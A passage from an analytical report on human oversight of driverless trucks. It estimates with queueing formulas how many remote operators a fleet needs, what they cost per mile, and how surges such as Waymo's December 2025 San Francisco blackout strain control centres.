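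Handoffs between two operators are closer to the aviation case because both parties are human. A shift may end while a truck is waiting on the shoulder with a partly solved problem. Under FAA's *Appendix D. Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014), the arriving controller reads the current status, watches the traffic and listens in before a spoken briefing. The new controller then states that they have taken over, and the old one notes the time and stays to check for anything they both missed. The procedure exists because people who rely on memory forget things, and FAA's *Explanation of Changes* describes a later addition requiring controllers to keep the checklist on display throughout the briefing. A truck control centre could adopt nearly all of this unchanged.

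### Preparing answers before the trouble arrives

Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (*Beyond safety drivers*, 2020) tried to make up for the lack of time to respond by having people answer before the vehicle needs the answer. They accept that one remote driver is too slow for an emergency, because the driver must understand the scene and react, and video and commands take time to cross the network. They also thought emergencies would matter more as the software improved. Sudden events already made up 53.5 percent of the interruptions to automated driving that Cruise, a robotaxi developer, reported in 2018.

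Their system would work as follows:

1. The vehicle's software continuously estimates how likely it is to need human help 10 to 30 seconds later.
2. If the likelihood passes a set threshold, the vehicle sends its data to a control centre.
3. The centre's software generates several ways the scene might develop and shows them to several people in driving simulators.
4. Each person responds to the simulated scene, and the centre sends the responses back to the vehicle.
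5. The vehicle stores them and, as events unfold, picks the one that fits what its sensors detect.

For the object on the interstate, one person might see a version with a car overtaking on the left and brake, while another might see a version with an empty left lane and change lanes. The truck stores both responses and uses the one that matches the traffic when it reaches the object. Nobody steers the real truck during this process, although the proposal calls these people "remote drivers" and would let them drive in cases that are not urgent.

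Hampshire and colleagues expect the whole process to take five seconds or less. At 65 mph, a forecast 10 to 30 seconds ahead covers about 290 to 870 metres. With 10 seconds' warning, a five-second process leaves the truck about 145 metres from the hazard. Firm braking takes about 140 metres, so an instruction to stop would arrive just in time, and a slightly slower one would be too late. With 30 seconds' warning, the truck would still have ample room, about 725 metres. But a forecast that far ahead is likely to be wrong more often, because the hazard may be around a bend, behind another truck or yet to happen.

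In their proposal, Hampshire and colleagues cite an average response time below 3.5 milliseconds. The figure comes from an earlier laboratory study that one of them, Walter Lasecki, co-wrote about a system called Bolt. University of Michigan's *Crowdsourcing in milliseconds* (2018) describes the study as a series of experiments with crowd workers, people who do small tasks online. The method was about a hundred times as fast as the fastest individual worker because people had answered beforehand and the computer only had to look up the result. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how long people need to judge a new scene. Hampshire and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were simple and fully controlled, and that real roads, with their enormous number of possible situations, remain a challenge.

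A stored answer is also useful only if the truck can tell which situation it is in. If its sensors can't distinguish a strip of tyre from a piece of steel, having an answer for each won't help. A person looking at the video might see immediately which it is, in which case a simple request for remote assistance would have been enough.

The other half of the proposal concerns who watches which vehicle. In one version, each company runs its own centre for its own vehicles. In another, modelled on the FAA, local, regional and national centres divide the work, and oversight passes from centre to centre as a vehicle moves. That would require common standards, so that any centre could understand any company's truck. It would also create handoffs where nothing is wrong. Controllers need these because they keep the aircraft in each piece of airspace apart, whereas a truck keeps its own distance from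 the vehicle in front. Aurora's specialists work in just two places, Coppell in Texas and Pittsburgh in Pennsylvania, according to Interiano. If a company's operators can help any of its trucks, a truck can cross a regional boundary without a handoff, so the second version makes sense only if local knowledge or shared centres bring some other benefit. (The proposal's staffing estimate, which uses passenger-car data, is a separate matter.)

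### Requests that never come

All these arrangements depend on the truck detecting that it needs help. If it doesn't, it sends no request, so the centre assigns nobody and the safe stop for unanswered requests never begins. A truck that has missed the danger looks the same on the operator's screen as one with nothing wrong.

Hampshire and colleagues open their case with a car crash. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was on board but was not watching the road. The car's lidar detected Herzberg six seconds before the impact, from about 378 feet away, but the software couldn't confidently identify her and did not select emergency braking until 1.3 seconds before the impact. Hampshire and colleagues argue that remote staff could have used the 4.7 seconds in between.

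That seems doubtful on their own figures. Their process may take five seconds, which is already too long, and it is supposed to start from a forecast at least ten seconds ahead, before the lidar had detected her. The software would also have had to send a request because of its own uncertainty. Braking for an unidentified object would not have required a network or an operator.

When the software is uncertain, it can request help from an operator. Designers can lower the level of uncertainty that triggers a request, but this also produces more false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a truck needs help in one minute out of every thousand. A detector that catches 95 percent of those minutes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others produces about ten false alarms for each real case. If designers adjust it to catch 99 percent and it then wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it produces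 about fifty. Operators who get that many false alarms may start to approve requests without checking them properly.

A lower threshold for requesting help makes no difference when the system is confident but wrong. It might classify the police officer in the lane as a roadworker standing safely behind a barrier, and drive on. Rudin and colleagues recommend several kinds of sensor and more than one way to raise an alert, so that a single failure cannot block the request. They also cite work on software that recognises when a vehicle is in a situation unlike any in its training and gradually shifts decisions to a human. This software should catch some of the confident mistakes, but it can fail too, especially if it relies on the same sensors.

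Operators could also check each truck from time to time, as Rudin and colleagues suggest. An operator who watches a truck for 20 seconds every ten minutes sees about 3 percent of its driving. That may be enough to notice a camera that has gradually gone out of focus, but almost certainly not an officer who steps into the road. Watching for longer would catch more, but it would bring the fleet closer to needing one operator per truck.

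Scheduling an operator in advance avoids part of the problem, because the operator joins whether or not the truck detects any difficulty. If a truck gets stuck at a crash site or the police phone in, staff can similarly mark the spot as an area to avoid or arrange for someone to watch the trucks that follow. The first truck to arrive still depends on its own software to detect that something is wrong.

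## How many trucks can one operator look after?

If trucks reliably detect when they need help, the number that one operator can serve depends mainly on how often they send requests and how long each request takes to handle. Under plausible assumptions, one operator on duty can advise about 20 trucks. If operators have to drive the trucks remotely through yards and city streets, the number falls to between five and seven. Published estimates range from fewer than two vehicles per operator to several thousand, largely because researchers have had to guess how often vehicles would request help.

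### Offered load

Suppose 200 driverless trucks are on the road. Each sends a request for help once every five hours on average, and an operator needs six minutes to deal with it. (These figures are invented, since no truck company publishes its own.) The control centre receives 40 requests an hour, which take 240 minutes of work, so on average four operators are busy at any moment. Engineers call this average the offered load, a = λ × h, where λ (lambda) is the number of requests per hour and h is the number of hours each one takes. Here, a = 40 × 0.1 = 4.

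The six minutes have to cover everything that keeps an operator from the next request, including writing up the case and any phone calls.

A centre with a load of four, meaning enough work to keep four operators constantly busy, needs more than four seats. Requests arrive at random, so operators are sometimes idle and sometimes have several trucks waiting. They can't save idle time for later, so with only four seats the queue would keep growing. The Erlang formulas give the number of spare seats needed.

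### From load to seats

The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published the formulas in 1917 for telephone exchanges, which had much the same problem. The simpler one, Erlang B, applies when a request that finds every operator busy goes away unanswered. With m seats, the chance of that is:

B = (aᵐ / m!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + a³/3! + … + aᵐ/m!)

The exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The terms in the second bracket give the relative likelihoods that zero, one, two, and so on up to all m operators are busy. The formula therefore gives the share of the time when all m operators are busy.

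Erlang C applies when requests wait their turn. The chance of having to wait is higher than B, because the requests in the queue keep operators busy for longer:

C = m × B ÷ (m − a × (1 − B))

For a load of 4 and 10 seats, B is 0.289 ÷ 54.44, or 0.53 percent, and C is 0.88 percent. Trucks that have to wait spend an average of h ÷ (m − a) waiting, which is six minutes divided by six, or one minute.

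| Seats for 200 trucks | Chance of waiting | Average wait, for trucks that wait | Trucks per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 6 minutes | 40 |
| 6 | 28% | 3 minutes | 33 |
| 8 | 6% | 1.5 minutes | 25 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 1 minute | 20 |
| 12 | 0.1% | 45 seconds | 17 |

With 10 seats, each seat serves 20 trucks, and eight or nine of the day's 960 requests have to wait. A minute's wait is acceptable for a truck on a wide shoulder but not for a moving truck that needs help within seconds, so Erlang B is a better guide for urgent requests.

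The operators in this example are busy only 40 percent of the time. Their spare time keeps the queue short, so little of it can go to another job. If they also checked each truck for 20 seconds every ten minutes, the checks alone would keep nearly seven of them busy. Together with the requests, that is more work than 10 people can do. The figure of 20 trucks per seat therefore applies only if operators answer requests without also watching the fleet.

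Fleet size also affects the ratio. At the same request rate, 20 trucks would need 3 seats (about 7 trucks per seat), while 2,000 trucks would need 57 (about 35 per seat). A small centre needs proportionally more spare capacity because a single extra request takes up a large share of its staff, so a company with 30 trucks may have a poor ratio even if its software is excellent. Dividing operators by region similarly increases the spare capacity needed.

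Both formulas assume that requests arrive independently of one another, an assumption that fails when one closed road stops ten trucks. Erlang C also assumes a particular spread of handling times, with many short requests and a few long ones. Hampshire and colleagues note that Erlang B holds for any spread with the same average. Neither formula accounts for how long a person can stay alert.

### Employees and cost per mile

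Staffing ten seats day and night takes 1,680 hours a week, or 42 employees working 40 hours each, with no allowance for breaks or holidays. According to May Mobility's reply to Senator Markey, the company's remote staff actively work for 6 hours 55 minutes of an 8-hour 15-minute day, with breaks taking up the rest. On that pattern, with five shifts a week, the centre would need 49 employees before allowing for holidays or illness. A more realistic figure is therefore 50, which may still be a little low.

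Fifty employees for 200 trucks is one employee for every four trucks, which sounds much less impressive than one seat for every 20 but is still far fewer people than driving the trucks would take. The trucks in this example run around the clock, and keeping all 200 moving would take 672 human drivers if each drove 50 hours a week.

At an assumed $40 an hour per seat, the centre costs $400 an hour. In an hour, 200 trucks travelling at 55 mph cover 11,000 miles, so the operators cost 3.6 cents per truck-mile. Paying 50 employees for full 40-hour weeks raises this to 4.3 cents.

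Human drivers cost an average of $1.028 a mile in 2025, with 81.8 cents going to wages and 21.0 cents to benefits, according to FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports*. The figures come from the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research organisation. Wages vary widely by type of carrier. FreightWaves' *Trucking costs outpaced consumer inflation in ’25* reports that in fleets of 101 to 250 trucks, they were 72.5 cents a mile at general truckload carriers and 95.3 cents at specialised ones. At either wage, remote operators who only give advice would cost a small fraction of what drivers do, and slightly less than tyres, which ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) puts at 5 cents a mile.

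The difference of roughly a dollar a mile is not all profit, because it has to pay for the automated driving system, the support vehicles, extra inspections and any other work drivers used to do. The other costs of running a truck remain, and they average about $1.31 of the $2.336 a mile that ATRI (2026) reports.

Most of the saving on operators comes from the first few trucks. If an operator costs $40 an hour and trucks travel at 55 mph, overseeing one truck costs 73 cents a mile. With five trucks per operator, the cost is about 15 cents per truck-mile, and with 20 it is 3.6 cents. Going from 20 to 40 would save less than 2 cents more. A company that has reached 20 therefore has little financial reason to assign each operator many more, especially if doing so leaves more trucks waiting in bad places.

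### When operators have to drive

Suppose instead that each five-hour trip includes two 20-minute segments that a person must drive remotely, one at each end. Each truck then needs 40 minutes of remote driving every five hours, so in a fleet of 200, an average of 26.7 trucks need a remote driver at any moment. Even if the sessions fitted together perfectly, the centre would need 27 seats, or one for about seven trucks.

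If the sessions came up at random, keeping the chance of waiting below 1 percent would take 41 seats, or one for about five trucks. The real figure should lie in between, since the centre can book operators in advance but trucks can run early or late. A longer delay is also acceptable for a truck waiting at a depot than for one on the highway.

With 27 to 41 seats, the operators cost 10 to 15 cents a mile. That is several times the cost of operators who only give advice, but still far less than a driver in each cab. Wages alone are therefore not enough reason to reject routine remote driving. Hiring and training up to four times as many people may be the greater difficulty.

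Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) went much further and simulated trucks that remote operators drove for every mile. Their paper, *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, covers freight in the Dutch province of South Holland. They took delivery tours from an existing model that uses truck diaries and assigned remote operators to 1 percent of them. When a truck was ready to leave, it joined a queue. The next free operator took up to three minutes to take it over, then drove it to its next stop. While that truck loaded or unloaded, the operator could drive another.

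All of the saving comes from those stops. The average tour lasted 7.37 hours, but trucks were driving for only 3.71 of them, so a perfect timetable would need about half as many operators as trucks. Once the simulation included random departures and compulsory rests, 0.6 operators per truck, or one operator for every 1.7 trucks, were enough to avoid delays. With 0.5 operators per truck, the work took 5 to 10 percent longer. With 0.3, trucks that had to queue during a nine-hour working day waited an average of 85 minutes.

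Madadi and colleagues also report a better result, in which 250 operators drive 800 trucks over 24 hours and save 67 percent of the labour. But they count all 800 conventional drivers for the whole day, although the average tour lasts less than seven and a half hours. Roughly, 800 tours of that length take 5,900 driver-hours, while staffing 250 seats for 24 hours takes 6,000 operator-hours. If the company pays drivers only for their own tours, the saving disappears. The 800 trucks were also not all out at once, so the ratio of trucks to operators overstates how many trucks each operator could serve at once. The nine-hour results are more reliable, and they suggest that remote driving without automation saves some labour on trips with many stops. It would save much less on long highway runs, where the truck rarely stops.

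### Estimates for passenger cars

Hampshire and colleagues estimated that one remote driver could replace 14,840 human drivers. They combined a national travel survey with reports of disengagements, in which a self-driving car on test stops driving itself or its safety driver takes over. They assumed one disengagement per 11,000 miles, ten minutes of an operator's time for each, and driverless vehicles making up a tenth of all vehicles. They then used the Erlang B queueing formula to calculate how many operators would be needed in the busiest hour so that only one request in a thousand would come when every operator was busy. The result was about one operator for every 200 million miles driven in a year, which is the distance about 14,840 Americans drive at the average of 13,476 miles each.

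Those people are motorists who drive about 37 miles a day, and most aren't paid to drive. The average truck in ATRI's survey covered 85,991 miles in 2025. On the same assumptions, about 2,300 trucks would cover 200 million miles in a year, which is still a large number but less than a sixth of the headline figure.

The estimate may need to come down further. The city tables in the paper list all the driving in each area, but nine-tenths of the vehicles would still have human drivers, who never call the centre. If the 200 million miles include that driving, each operator supports only 20 million driverless miles, or the work of about 230 trucks. Hampshire and colleagues also call their staffing figures a lower bound, because several people might be assigned to the same request.

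Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, used Erlang C to estimate the staff needed if every vehicle in the United States drove itself. He multiplied the number of vehicles on the road in the busiest hour, about 25.3 million during the day shift, by the rate of help requests per vehicle, and allowed one, five or ten minutes per request. He assumed 12-hour shifts, with four days on and four days off, and his figures include all employees, not just those on duty at one time.

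If each vehicle needed help once every 397 hours, the country would need between 4,074 and 37,538 remote operators, depending on how long each request took. At five minutes per request, it would need 19,072, or more than 4,000 moving vehicles for each operator's seat. But if each vehicle needed help once an hour for ten minutes, the country would need 14.4 million operators, more than three times the 4.4 million people whom Goodall counts as working drivers. Both estimates use the same formula, and nearly all of the difference comes from the assumed request rate.

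Goodall also had to decide how often a request could be allowed to find no operator free. He reasoned that this should happen no more often than a human driver becomes incapacitated, for example by a heart attack. He had no figures for drivers, so he used records of medical events among American airline pilots and arrived at a target of about one failure in 4.3 million hours. In the case he tested, tightening the target from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a factor of ten million, added only 6.3 percent to the workforce. The target matters more for a small fleet. In the 200-truck example, reducing the chance of waiting from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the number of seats needed from 10 to 18.

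These two studies agree that one person could serve thousands of vehicles, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because both appear to rely on one company's report about its test cars, which were driving in California with a person on board. Goodall's 397 hours comes from Waymo's 2018 report of one disengagement per 17,847 kilometres (about 11,090 miles), almost certainly the figure that Hampshire and colleagues rounded to 11,000. Goodall points out that a disengagement isn't the same as a request for help, and that future vehicles may well request help more often. He converted distance to hours at an average speed of 45 km/h. A truck at 55 mph covers the same distance in about 200 hours, so if problems depend on distance, trucks would request help about twice as often per hour as his cars.

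*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) calculates how many people are needed to supervise self-driving cars only while they merge onto a highway. This narrower task removes the need to guess how often software gets stuck. An operator takes control if the merging car and a car already on the highway could both reach the merge point within the next few seconds, and keeps it until the merge is over. This takes an estimated 15 to 60 seconds, including the time to understand the scene. A merging car can't wait for a free operator, so the study uses Erlang B, a formula for systems without a queue.

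In the main example, 10,000 vehicles an hour join the highway from all its ramps. If all of them were self-driving and each needed 30 seconds of an operator's time, they would keep 83 operators busy. But many merges need no supervision because no other vehicles are nearby, and cooperation between vehicles reduces the need for operators further. A self-driving car on the highway can slow down to open a gap, which also holds back the human drivers behind it. In one calculation, 15 such cars on a circular road lower the upper bound on the chance that any given human-driven car triggers a call to an operator by about 68 percent. As more cars cooperate, each operator can therefore look after more of them.

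The study is purely theoretical and assumes free-flowing traffic in a single lane. The cooperating car may even stop to let another in, which would be dangerous for a loaded truck on an interstate. Supervising every merge would take few people, however. If each of the 200 trucks merged twice in a five-hour trip and needed a minute each time, an average of only 1.3 more trucks would need an operator at any moment. The risk of passing control to a person at highway speed is a much stronger objection than the staffing.

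### Waymo's 70 agents

The best real-world figure, one remote assistance agent to about 43 cars, comes from Waymo's robotaxis. In a February 2026 reply to Senator Markey, Waymo said it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of more than 3,000 cars.

But many of those cars are charging, parked or being cleaned at any given moment. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver, or roughly 24,000 miles an hour. Goodall gives average speeds of 22 km/h on San Francisco's main streets and 45 km/h for American driving as a whole. At those speeds, between 850 and 1,750 cars would be moving on average, or about 12 to 25 for each agent. The same correction applies to trucks. At 55 mph, a truck covers 85,991 miles in only 18 percent of the hours in a year, so a company that used its trucks no more than carriers do now would need to own about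 1,100 to keep 200 on the road. With 10 operator seats, it would have one seat for every 110 trucks it owned, but one for every 20 on the road.

Waymo's four million miles a week come to about 208 million a year. Hampshire and colleagues' earlier estimate implies that this mileage would need one operator, or perhaps ten if their figure includes ordinary cars, but Waymo has 70. Part of the gap comes from work that disengagement reports never counted. For example, Waymo's agents check whether a car is empty or clean, and a specialised team responds to collisions, speaks to police and arranges towing. The company may also keep more people on duty than it needs. But the gap is so large that disengagements are probably a poor measure of how much help vehicles need.

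It is harder to work out from the 70 agents how often the cars request help, because that depends on how long each request takes. If agents were busy half the time, the number would fit a 30-second request every 6 miles or a ten-minute request every 110 miles. Waymo says its interactions typically last only seconds, which points towards short, frequent requests. It also says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, so many may take up almost no agent time.

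| Estimate | What people do | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hampshire and colleagues | Help cars past trouble | One request per 11,000 miles, 10 minutes each | One operator per 200 million miles a year |
| Goodall | Take over cars on request | One request in 397 hours, 5 minutes each | 19,072 employees for all US vehicles |
| Madadi and colleagues | Drive trucks on every trip | Trucks drive for half of each tour | 0.6 operators per truck without delay |
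| Hickert and colleagues | Supervise highway merges | 15 to 60 seconds per merge | Fewer operators per car as more cars cooperate |
| Waymo (actual staffing) | Advise robotaxis and respond to incidents | None | About 70 agents for over 3,000 cars, perhaps 12 to 25 moving cars each |

### If the request rate is wrong

None of the seven companies that replied to Markey, including Aurora, disclosed how often their remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material" to judging its system, but said requests per mile had fallen over time. That number matters most for staffing, however. The figure of once in five hours could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two or more.

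| Each of 200 trucks asks | Offered load | Seats needed | Trucks per seat | Cost per truck-mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 20 | 32 | 6 | 11.6 cents |
| Once in 2.5 hours | 8 | 16 | 12.5 | 5.8 cents |
| Once in 5 hours | 4 | 10 | 20 | 3.6 cents |
| Once in 10 hours | 2 | 7 | 29 | 2.5 cents |

In all four rows, each request takes six minutes and the chance of waiting is below 1 percent. Doubling the request rate raises the number of seats needed by 60 percent, but halving it lowers the number by only 30 percent, because a smaller load needs proportionally more spare capacity. Changing the length of requests has the same effect, so the centre would also need 16 seats if requests took 12 minutes instead of six.

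A wrong guess about how often trucks will request help costs little if the company can correct it, since even 32 seats would cost less than 12 cents a mile. The danger is having too few staff for the actual rate. If the centre has 10 seats and requests come in twice as often as planned, 41 percent of them have to wait, for an average of three minutes. Requests could double without any fault in the software, for instance if the company adds customers whose yards are hard to navigate, or adopts a rule like Kodiak's that a truck which has pulled over must wait for the control centre before moving again.

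## What happens when many trucks need help at once?

One event that stops dozens of trucks can leave a control centre far behind within minutes, even if it has plenty of staff for an ordinary day. The Erlang formulas, which gave one seat for every 20 trucks in the 200-truck example, assume that trucks get stuck independently of one another. This is probably the weakest assumption in the staffing estimates. A company that guesses the average request rate wrongly will find out from its first few weeks of records, but those records may not include an event that stops many trucks at once, such as an ice storm.

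Hampshire and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree, where the first vehicle to reach it may need help and the vehicles close behind may need it for the same reason. Ice can take every truck in a region outside its operational design domain on the same night, and a faulty software update can stop trucks that are hundreds of miles apart. Requests can also surge when a problem ends. Kodiak requires a truck that has pulled over to wait for the control centre, so every truck that stopped for fog would need permission to leave once the fog lifted.

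Driverless trucks are more likely than robotaxis to need help at the same time because they share a few long roads. A robotaxi can often turn onto another street, but a truck between two interstate exits has no other road to take, and the next driverless truck may be only a couple of miles behind it.

### Forty trucks and ten operators

Suppose 40 of the 200 trucks stop at once for the same closure, and each needs 6 minutes of an operator's time. With 10 operators on duty, the first 10 trucks get help immediately, the next 10 after 6 minutes, the next 10 after 12 minutes, and the last 10 after 18 minutes.

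That is the best case, because it assumes that all ten operators are idle and no other trucks need them. Normally about four are already busy, and the other 160 trucks keep sending about 32 requests an hour. If operators take requests in order, the last truck at the closure waits about 20 minutes. If they answer the ordinary requests first, it waits about 30 minutes. Either way, the queue takes roughly half an hour to clear, and about 16 trucks elsewhere send requests during that time.

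At many closures, requests would build up more slowly. If all 200 trucks ran the 219-mile route between Dallas and Houston at 55 mph, half in each direction, about 25 an hour would reach a closure on one side of the road. Ten operators could handle that. About 15 percent of requests would have to wait, for less than two minutes on average. But the number of trucks matters less than how close together their requests come. If police let nobody through for an hour and a half and then start waving traffic over the shoulder, nearly 40 trucks will have collected there, and they may all need help within a few minutes.

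### Why spare seats have to grow with the batch

Daw and Pender (2018), in *On the Distributions of Infinite Server Queues with Batch Arrivals*, analyse requests that arrive in groups. In their basic model, batches of n requests arrive at random times and the number of operators is unlimited. No real centre has unlimited staff, but the model shows how many operators would be busy if no request had to wait.

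A new batch occupies n operators, then n − 1 when the first of them finishes, and so on down to zero. Let λ be the number of batches per hour and h the average handling time in hours. The number of batches with exactly j requests left then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events, with an average of λh ÷ j. Multiplying each of these numbers by j and adding them up gives the number of busy operators. Its average is nλh, the same as if the requests had come singly, but its variance (a measure of spread) is larger. Dividing the variance by the average gives a quantity called peakedness:

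z = variance ÷ average = (n + 1) ÷ 2

In the 200-truck example, requests keep four operators busy on average. The table shows how much demand varies around that average if the same requests come in batches.

| How 40 requests an hour arrive | Average operators busy | Standard deviation | Peakedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| In threes | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| In sevens | 4 | 4 | 4 |
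| All 40 together, about once an hour | 4 | 9.1 | 20.5 |

The formula assumes that handling times vary widely. If every truck took six minutes, a whole batch would finish together and the peakedness would be n, or 40 in the last row. Trucks at the same closure have much the same problem, so the true figure is probably between the formula's value and n.

Hampshire and colleagues included peakedness in their staffing estimates for passenger cars. They calculate that the Dallas area would need 62 remote drivers in the busiest hour if requests came independently, 67 if requests were bursty (a peakedness of 2), and 76 if they were highly bursty (a peakedness of 4). Smaller areas need proportionally more extra staff. The estimate for New Orleans rises from 13 to 18, an increase of 38 percent, compared with 23 percent in Dallas.

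The increase of a quarter assumes a peakedness of 4, which corresponds to batches of only seven vehicles. A fallen tree might affect that many, but an ice storm would affect far more. The method also relies on a bell curve, but Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2025) prove in *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* that demand does not settle into one as batches grow. Instead, it rises suddenly and then drains away, like the water in a reservoir after a storm. They conclude that spare staff must grow in direct proportion to batch size just to keep waiting from becoming almost certain.

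Highway closures can erase the staffing advantage of a large fleet. When trucks request help independently, a fleet of 2,000 needs only 57 seats, or one for about 35 trucks. But if the company runs ten times as many trucks on the same highways, a closure that used to stop 40 will stop 400. The last of them would wait about 40 minutes, and the queue would take about an hour and a half to clear. Handling 400 trucks as quickly as the small centre handled 40 would take 100 seats, which brings the ratio back to 20 trucks per seat. A company that expands onto new highways instead should keep more of the advantage, at least until a storm covers several highways at once.

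Preparing answers in advance can make batches even larger. In a January 2020 paper on staffing remote support centres, Daw and colleagues point out that each vehicle that needs help then creates its own batch of tasks, because several people have to respond to simulated scenes. If 40 trucks each sent five scenes, the centre would have 200 tasks.

### The San Francisco power cut

The best-documented surge in help requests so far involved robotaxis. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars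 stood at intersections waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion.

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level. Darkness may have played a part, since that is roughly when the sun sets in San Francisco in December, though Waymo doesn't suggest it. The company suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

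Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a county transport authority's summary of a hearing in March 2026, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to count stops as cars.

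The delays also affected other people. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The same event overloaded both the hotline and the separate service that advises the cars. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because stopping new trips does not clear the cars already on the road.

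Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure. That seems mostly right, though a rule in the software contributed. The cars could usually cross a dark intersection, but Waymo had programmed them in its early days to request confirmation as a precaution. The rule did little harm in smaller outages, but by December it could produce more requests than the agents could answer promptly.

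Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the March hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for ranking problems by priority. It would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond. The changes should help in the next power cut, but marking a blackout would do little about the blocked roads and damaged bridges that an earthquake would cause.

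Interstates have no traffic lights, so a power cut would mainly affect trucks on the city streets at either end of a trip. But a truck stuck at an intersection would block more of it than a car would, and firefighters would find the truck much harder to move.

### When the authorities stop every vehicle

Governments could also cause a surge on purpose. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, considers how they might clear the roads of a whole region, as Boston did in 2013 during the search for a marathon bombing suspect. That lockdown was voluntary. Enforcing one takes many police officers, but automated vehicles would make it much easier. Authorities could jam wireless signals (which US law forbids state and local agencies to do), enter road closures in the vehicles' digital maps, or put out traffic cones, which automated vehicles obey.

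Goodall doubts that remote operators could drive the stranded vehicles instead. He had previously estimated that 19,072 operators could support all driving in the United States if vehicles rarely needed help. But he calculates that 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at an average moment. Only about a quarter of the operators would be on duty at any given time, so even if all of those on duty worked on Boston, each would have about 30 vehicles to drive.

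This is an extreme case, and most of the vehicles would not need a person to drive them. If a false closure on a map had stopped them, correcting the map could release them all. Trucks have a further advantage because a dispatcher who sees the closure can keep them at the depot, although dispatchers would have much less warning of cones on an interstate.

### Which remedies are worth paying for?

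A truck company should probably start by making sure that its trucks can wait safely, because that makes every other delay less dangerous. A 20-minute wait is a minor delay on a wide shoulder but could kill someone in a live lane. The company therefore has to avoid roads with long stretches without a shoulder, and it needs more backup equipment to get a faulty truck off the road. Shoulder space can also run out, since forty trucks, each about 75 feet long, would fill more than half a mile even if they parked bumper to bumper. Ambulances may need that space to reach a crash. A software fault might also stop a truck before it reaches the shoulder.

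Applying one answer to many trucks does the most to shorten the queue. Suppose one operator takes six minutes to find a way around the closure, and the team then needs 30 seconds per truck to check that it suits the other 39. If all ten operators are free, the last truck can leave after about 8 minutes instead of 24. The company needs software that recognises which trucks share a problem, and it has to accept that a wrong answer could send 40 trucks the wrong way. The checks are therefore worth the time, since a truck that has already passed the last exit can't use the same detour as one that hasn't. A shared answer won't help much after an ice storm if every truck has stopped in a different place with a different problem.

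Ranking requests by danger takes little effort. If five of the 40 trucks are in live lanes, free operators can deal with those first while the other 35 wait on the shoulder. But the total work stays the same, and a truck that misjudges its own position may end up at the back of the queue. Order can also matter when vehicles block each other. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so operators may need to free one vehicle before they can free the next. This is hard if the system treats every vehicle as a separate case.

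If forecasters predict an ice storm, the company can hold trucks at depots. Holding 50 trucks for four hours forgoes about 11,000 truck-miles, as much as the whole 200-truck fleet covers in an hour. This doesn't help trucks already on the road, and depots can lose power, as some of Waymo's facilities did during the San Francisco outage. When the storm ends, the trucks also need to leave at intervals, because releasing them all at once would only postpone the surge in requests for help.

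Reserve staff are the most expensive remedy. Starting work on all 40 trucks at once, on top of the ordinary requests, would take about 50 seats. At $40 an hour each, those seats would cost 18 cents per truck-mile instead of 3.6 cents, and the operators would be busy only 8 percent of the time. That is still far less than the cost of human drivers, so a company could justify the expense if the waits were dangerous enough. Daw and colleagues found that New York City's Covid-19 contact tracers, who also received their cases in batches, benefited significantly from having more staff than national guidelines recommended. They might have done even better if the cases had arrived more evenly.

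Staff on call at home would cost less, but anyone who takes half an hour to reach a desk would arrive as the 40-truck queue was clearing. Dispatchers and trainers in the same building could help sooner if the company had trained them for the job. Two companies could also share reserve staff, which would work well if one of them had a faulty update but badly if an ice storm stopped both fleets.

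## Should operators specialise by place?

A company with 200 trucks on the road probably shouldn't divide its operators by region. Doing so would double the number of operator seats it needs, and any operator can learn much of what a local one knows from training or on-screen notes. Larger fleets would need proportionally fewer extra seats, though, and a few difficult depots may justify a specialist even in a small fleet.

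### What a local operator would know

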